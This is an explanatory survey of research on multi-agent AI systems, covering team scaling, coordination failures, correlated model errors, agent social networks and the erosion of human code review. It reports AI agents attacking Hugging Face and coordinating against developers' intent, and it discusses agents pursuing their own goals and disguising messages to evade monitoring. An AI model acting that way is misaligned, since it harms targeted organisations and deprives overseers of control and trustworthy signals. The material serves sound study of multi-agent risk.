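Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations of model, task and working arrangement. Each team had the same tools and instructions as the single agent and the same total budget for reasoning. The teams came in four kinds:

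- **Independent.** The agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Decentralised.** The agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Centralised.** A lead agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- **Hybrid.** A lead agent does the same, but the others can also send some messages directly to one another.

The table gives the single agents' average success rate and how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did relative to it.

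| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
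| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did best when the work divided naturally. In financial analysis, one agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, needed a few steps in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

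The fixed budget makes the comparison fair but limits what we can infer about a future organisation of AIs. An average trial used about 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text), so each agent in a team of four had about 1,200. When a company with one worker hires three more, it gets four times the working hours. An AI company that badly wanted a result could likewise give every agent a full budget, and the team might then do much better.

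Communication takes up more of the budget as teams grow. Kim and colleagues estimated that *n* agents need a total of

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. By this formula ten agents need about 157 turns, whereas single agents used about 7. If we extended it to 1,000 agents, each of them would need about 400 turns. But the largest team in the study had nine agents, and the number of turns depends heavily on who has to talk to whom. With three agents, independent teams averaged 11 turns and decentralised teams 26. A large organisation of AIs could save many turns by having levels of managers, as companies do.

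Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If they are right, teams should become less useful as models improve. The rule held for 15 of the 16 pairings of model and task set in software and command-line work. However, the study used only six sets of tasks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the term for the 45% ceiling in their statistical model was no longer significant. Their most robust result was that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. Even if the ceiling is real, teams may still help better models, because people tend to give those models harder tasks, and a single agent may fail most of them too.

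*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found an optimum of about eight agents for developing applications, the team size that used the fewest tokens per agent. Someone who cared more about speed than token use might still choose a larger team. The paper's title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

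### How teams fail

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams of agents working independently failed at 63% of tasks overall, compared with 53% for single agents. The agents in these teams did not check each other's work, so mistakes went into the final answer uncaught. Teams that had a lead agent or held a debate failed about as often as single agents.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which Pan and colleagues had human experts examine five open-source systems of AI agents on 150 tasks. The experts identified fourteen kinds of failure, including agents ignoring their assigned roles, repeating work, forgetting earlier information and failing to check results properly. Clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve these problems.

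Better models may not be enough either. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion from Cemri and colleagues, who collected more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven systems. They compare the agents to human organisations, where even "sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" under a flawed structure. The comparison is reasonable, but a flawed structure may not hold AIs back for as long. People often need years to reform a company or a court, while developers can reorganise a team of agents and try again the same day.

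*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes between agents that fail incompetently, because they are unreliable, and agents that fail competently, by pursuing their own goals in ways that make the whole group behave badly. Greater capability should reduce incompetent failures, such as forgetting information and repeating work, but it could make competent failures worse.

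People might catch some failures early by monitoring what agents write to one another. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures for this purpose, though the classification still needs testing in more open-ended use. Such monitoring would be most useful against misunderstandings, because agents deliberately working against their users would have a reason to make their messages look normal.

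### How often models make the same mistake

Agents can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

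Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. So we can't assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

Random choice is a low standard, though, because people and models alike often find one wrong answer more tempting than the others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make two models seem to share an error when both were right. The 60% is a rate of agreement, not the correlation *r* in the formula for averaging estimates, so we can't use it to calculate how many independent judges a group of models is equivalent to.

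Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. They had models rank real résumés for employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, since 0.75<sup>20</sup> is about 0.003. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom one model underrated would often have been rejected by other employers too.

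Voting also works less well when models make the same mistakes. If 15 models each answered 80% of questions correctly and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 real models was right only 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

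People share mistakes too, so we need a human comparison. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides one for reviews of scientific papers, using the judgements of 45 scientists. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, and two AI reviewers did so 20.9% of the time. The AI reviewers were often useful, since 82% of the points that only they raised were correct. A human and an AI overlapped only 5.1% of the time, so replacing one person on a panel with an AI would preserve most of its variety, but replacing everyone with AIs would not.

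### Societies of thought

Evans and colleagues' description of debates inside single models draws on experiments by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They collected the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems. They then used another AI model to identify signs of conversation in the text, such as a question followed by its answer, or an objection to an earlier idea. These signs were much more common in the reasoning models' text than in that of comparable models without the same training. For example, DeepSeek-R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions followed by answers, after adjusting for length.

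This comparison can't establish that conversation improves the answers, because the models also differ in other ways. So the researchers intervened directly, mostly using a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, it could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

- **Amplifying a feature.** In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they amplified it, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed it the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8%.
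- **Rewarding correct answers.** They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, with rewards for accuracy and correct formatting. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it also began to question and contradict itself more.
- **Starting with dialogues.** Before this kind of training, some models studied solutions written as conversations and others studied solutions to the same problems written as monologues. The first group learned faster. At one stage Qwen scored 38% after dialogues and 28% after monologues, and later in training a small Llama model scored 40% and 18%.

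The amplification experiment shows that the feature affects accuracy, but debate may not be the reason. The amplified model also checked its results about six more times per problem, which would help with this puzzle even with only one voice. Amplifying randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than amplifying unrelated features, so most of the gain came from something particular to the selected feature.

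Training on dialogues is better evidence that conversation itself helps, because both groups saw the same problems and correct answers. But a Qwen model that had studied neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues. It also developed conversational habits on its own, so the dialogues seem to have helped the other model learn sooner what it could have learned anyway. The models in these training experiments had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

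If this also happens in much larger models, a single superintelligence could get some of the benefits of a group, though its voices would all share the same training.

### Agents left to themselves

In these experiments, people decided how the agents would work together. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, leaves more of this to the agents. They can post, comment and vote in forums on different topics. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents.

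*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Many of the statistical patterns resembled those in human online communities. But language models are trained on a great deal of human conversation, so they could reproduce its patterns without forming relationships or learning from one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) looked for sustained conversations and concluded that the agents were either imitating human behaviour superficially or socialising in a very different way.

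People also dispute how much of Moltbook is the agents' own work, since humans may influence or impersonate them. Even if all of it were genuine, counting posts and replies would not show that the agents had anything like cumulative culture. For that, we would need to see later agents improve on techniques that earlier ones left, as the players in Derex's arrowhead experiment did.

Agents on Moltbook have no common task, so they have little reason to cooperate. During a test in July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 joined a common effort.

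OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, so developers cannot count on agents working separately just because nobody told them to cooperate. We don't know how much having so many agents helped, because nobody has run the same test with only a few. About 500 of the agents did not join, which suggests that similar agents in similar circumstances will not always act together.

### Rewriting Bun

Companies are also using large numbers of agents deliberately. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 running at once. We can't learn much about coordination from a figure like this, because each agent could be doing a separate job.

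*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one large project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, in the programming language Zig. In 2026 he used Claude to translate it into Rust in 11 days, and he was the only engineer supervising about 50 agent workflows. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of how well Claude performed.

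For the main part of the work, Sumner ran four groups of 16 Claudes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, or roughly 4,200 lines a day each. Two reviews checked every change for faults. The code still would not compile at first, meaning the computer could not turn it into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, later found signs of the new version in Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

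The project suited a large team unusually well. The old program showed what the new one had to do, different agents could work on different parts, and the compiler reported many of their mistakes. A team developing a new product or planning a political campaign would have much less to guide it.

Sumner also organised the work himself. He decided how to divide it, and changed the division when progress was too slow. His account is therefore better evidence that one person can direct dozens of agents than that agents can organise themselves. Being able to direct that many agents matters too, because a small group of people who wanted power would need fewer human helpers.

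### Human reviewers

Agents can write code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting it. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

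| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

AI may not have caused all of the increase in output. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. Developers chose how much to use it, so even this estimate is uncertain. The number of pull requests is also only a rough measure of useful work, though the typical pull request got larger over the period.

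Developers' output rose by about 44% in newer parts of the code after they adopted AI, but only by about 12% in the oldest parts, where the effect was not statistically significant. This may be because working on old code takes knowledge that nobody has written down. Grace suggests the same is true of factories. But the newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

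The company's pull requests roughly tripled while its number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People commented on a smaller share of the changes, and AI reviewed many more. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. This may mean the AI reviews were good enough, but He and colleagues caution that their measures miss some defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

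Anthropic has had a similar experience. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there, as Amdahl's law would predict. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Writing code faster evidently does little to speed up some of the other steps between an idea and a product people use.

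These bottlenecks would not all slow a more capable AI equally. Customers may take just as long to adopt a product however quickly AI produces it, but people can hand reviewing over to AI whenever they choose. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were within months of the target. AI is also getting better at related work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

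Human review is one of the main ways people notice when agents are doing something they shouldn't, but it also slows agents down. Companies that compete on output therefore have a reason to hand more of the reviewing to agents, even if they would all be safer keeping it.
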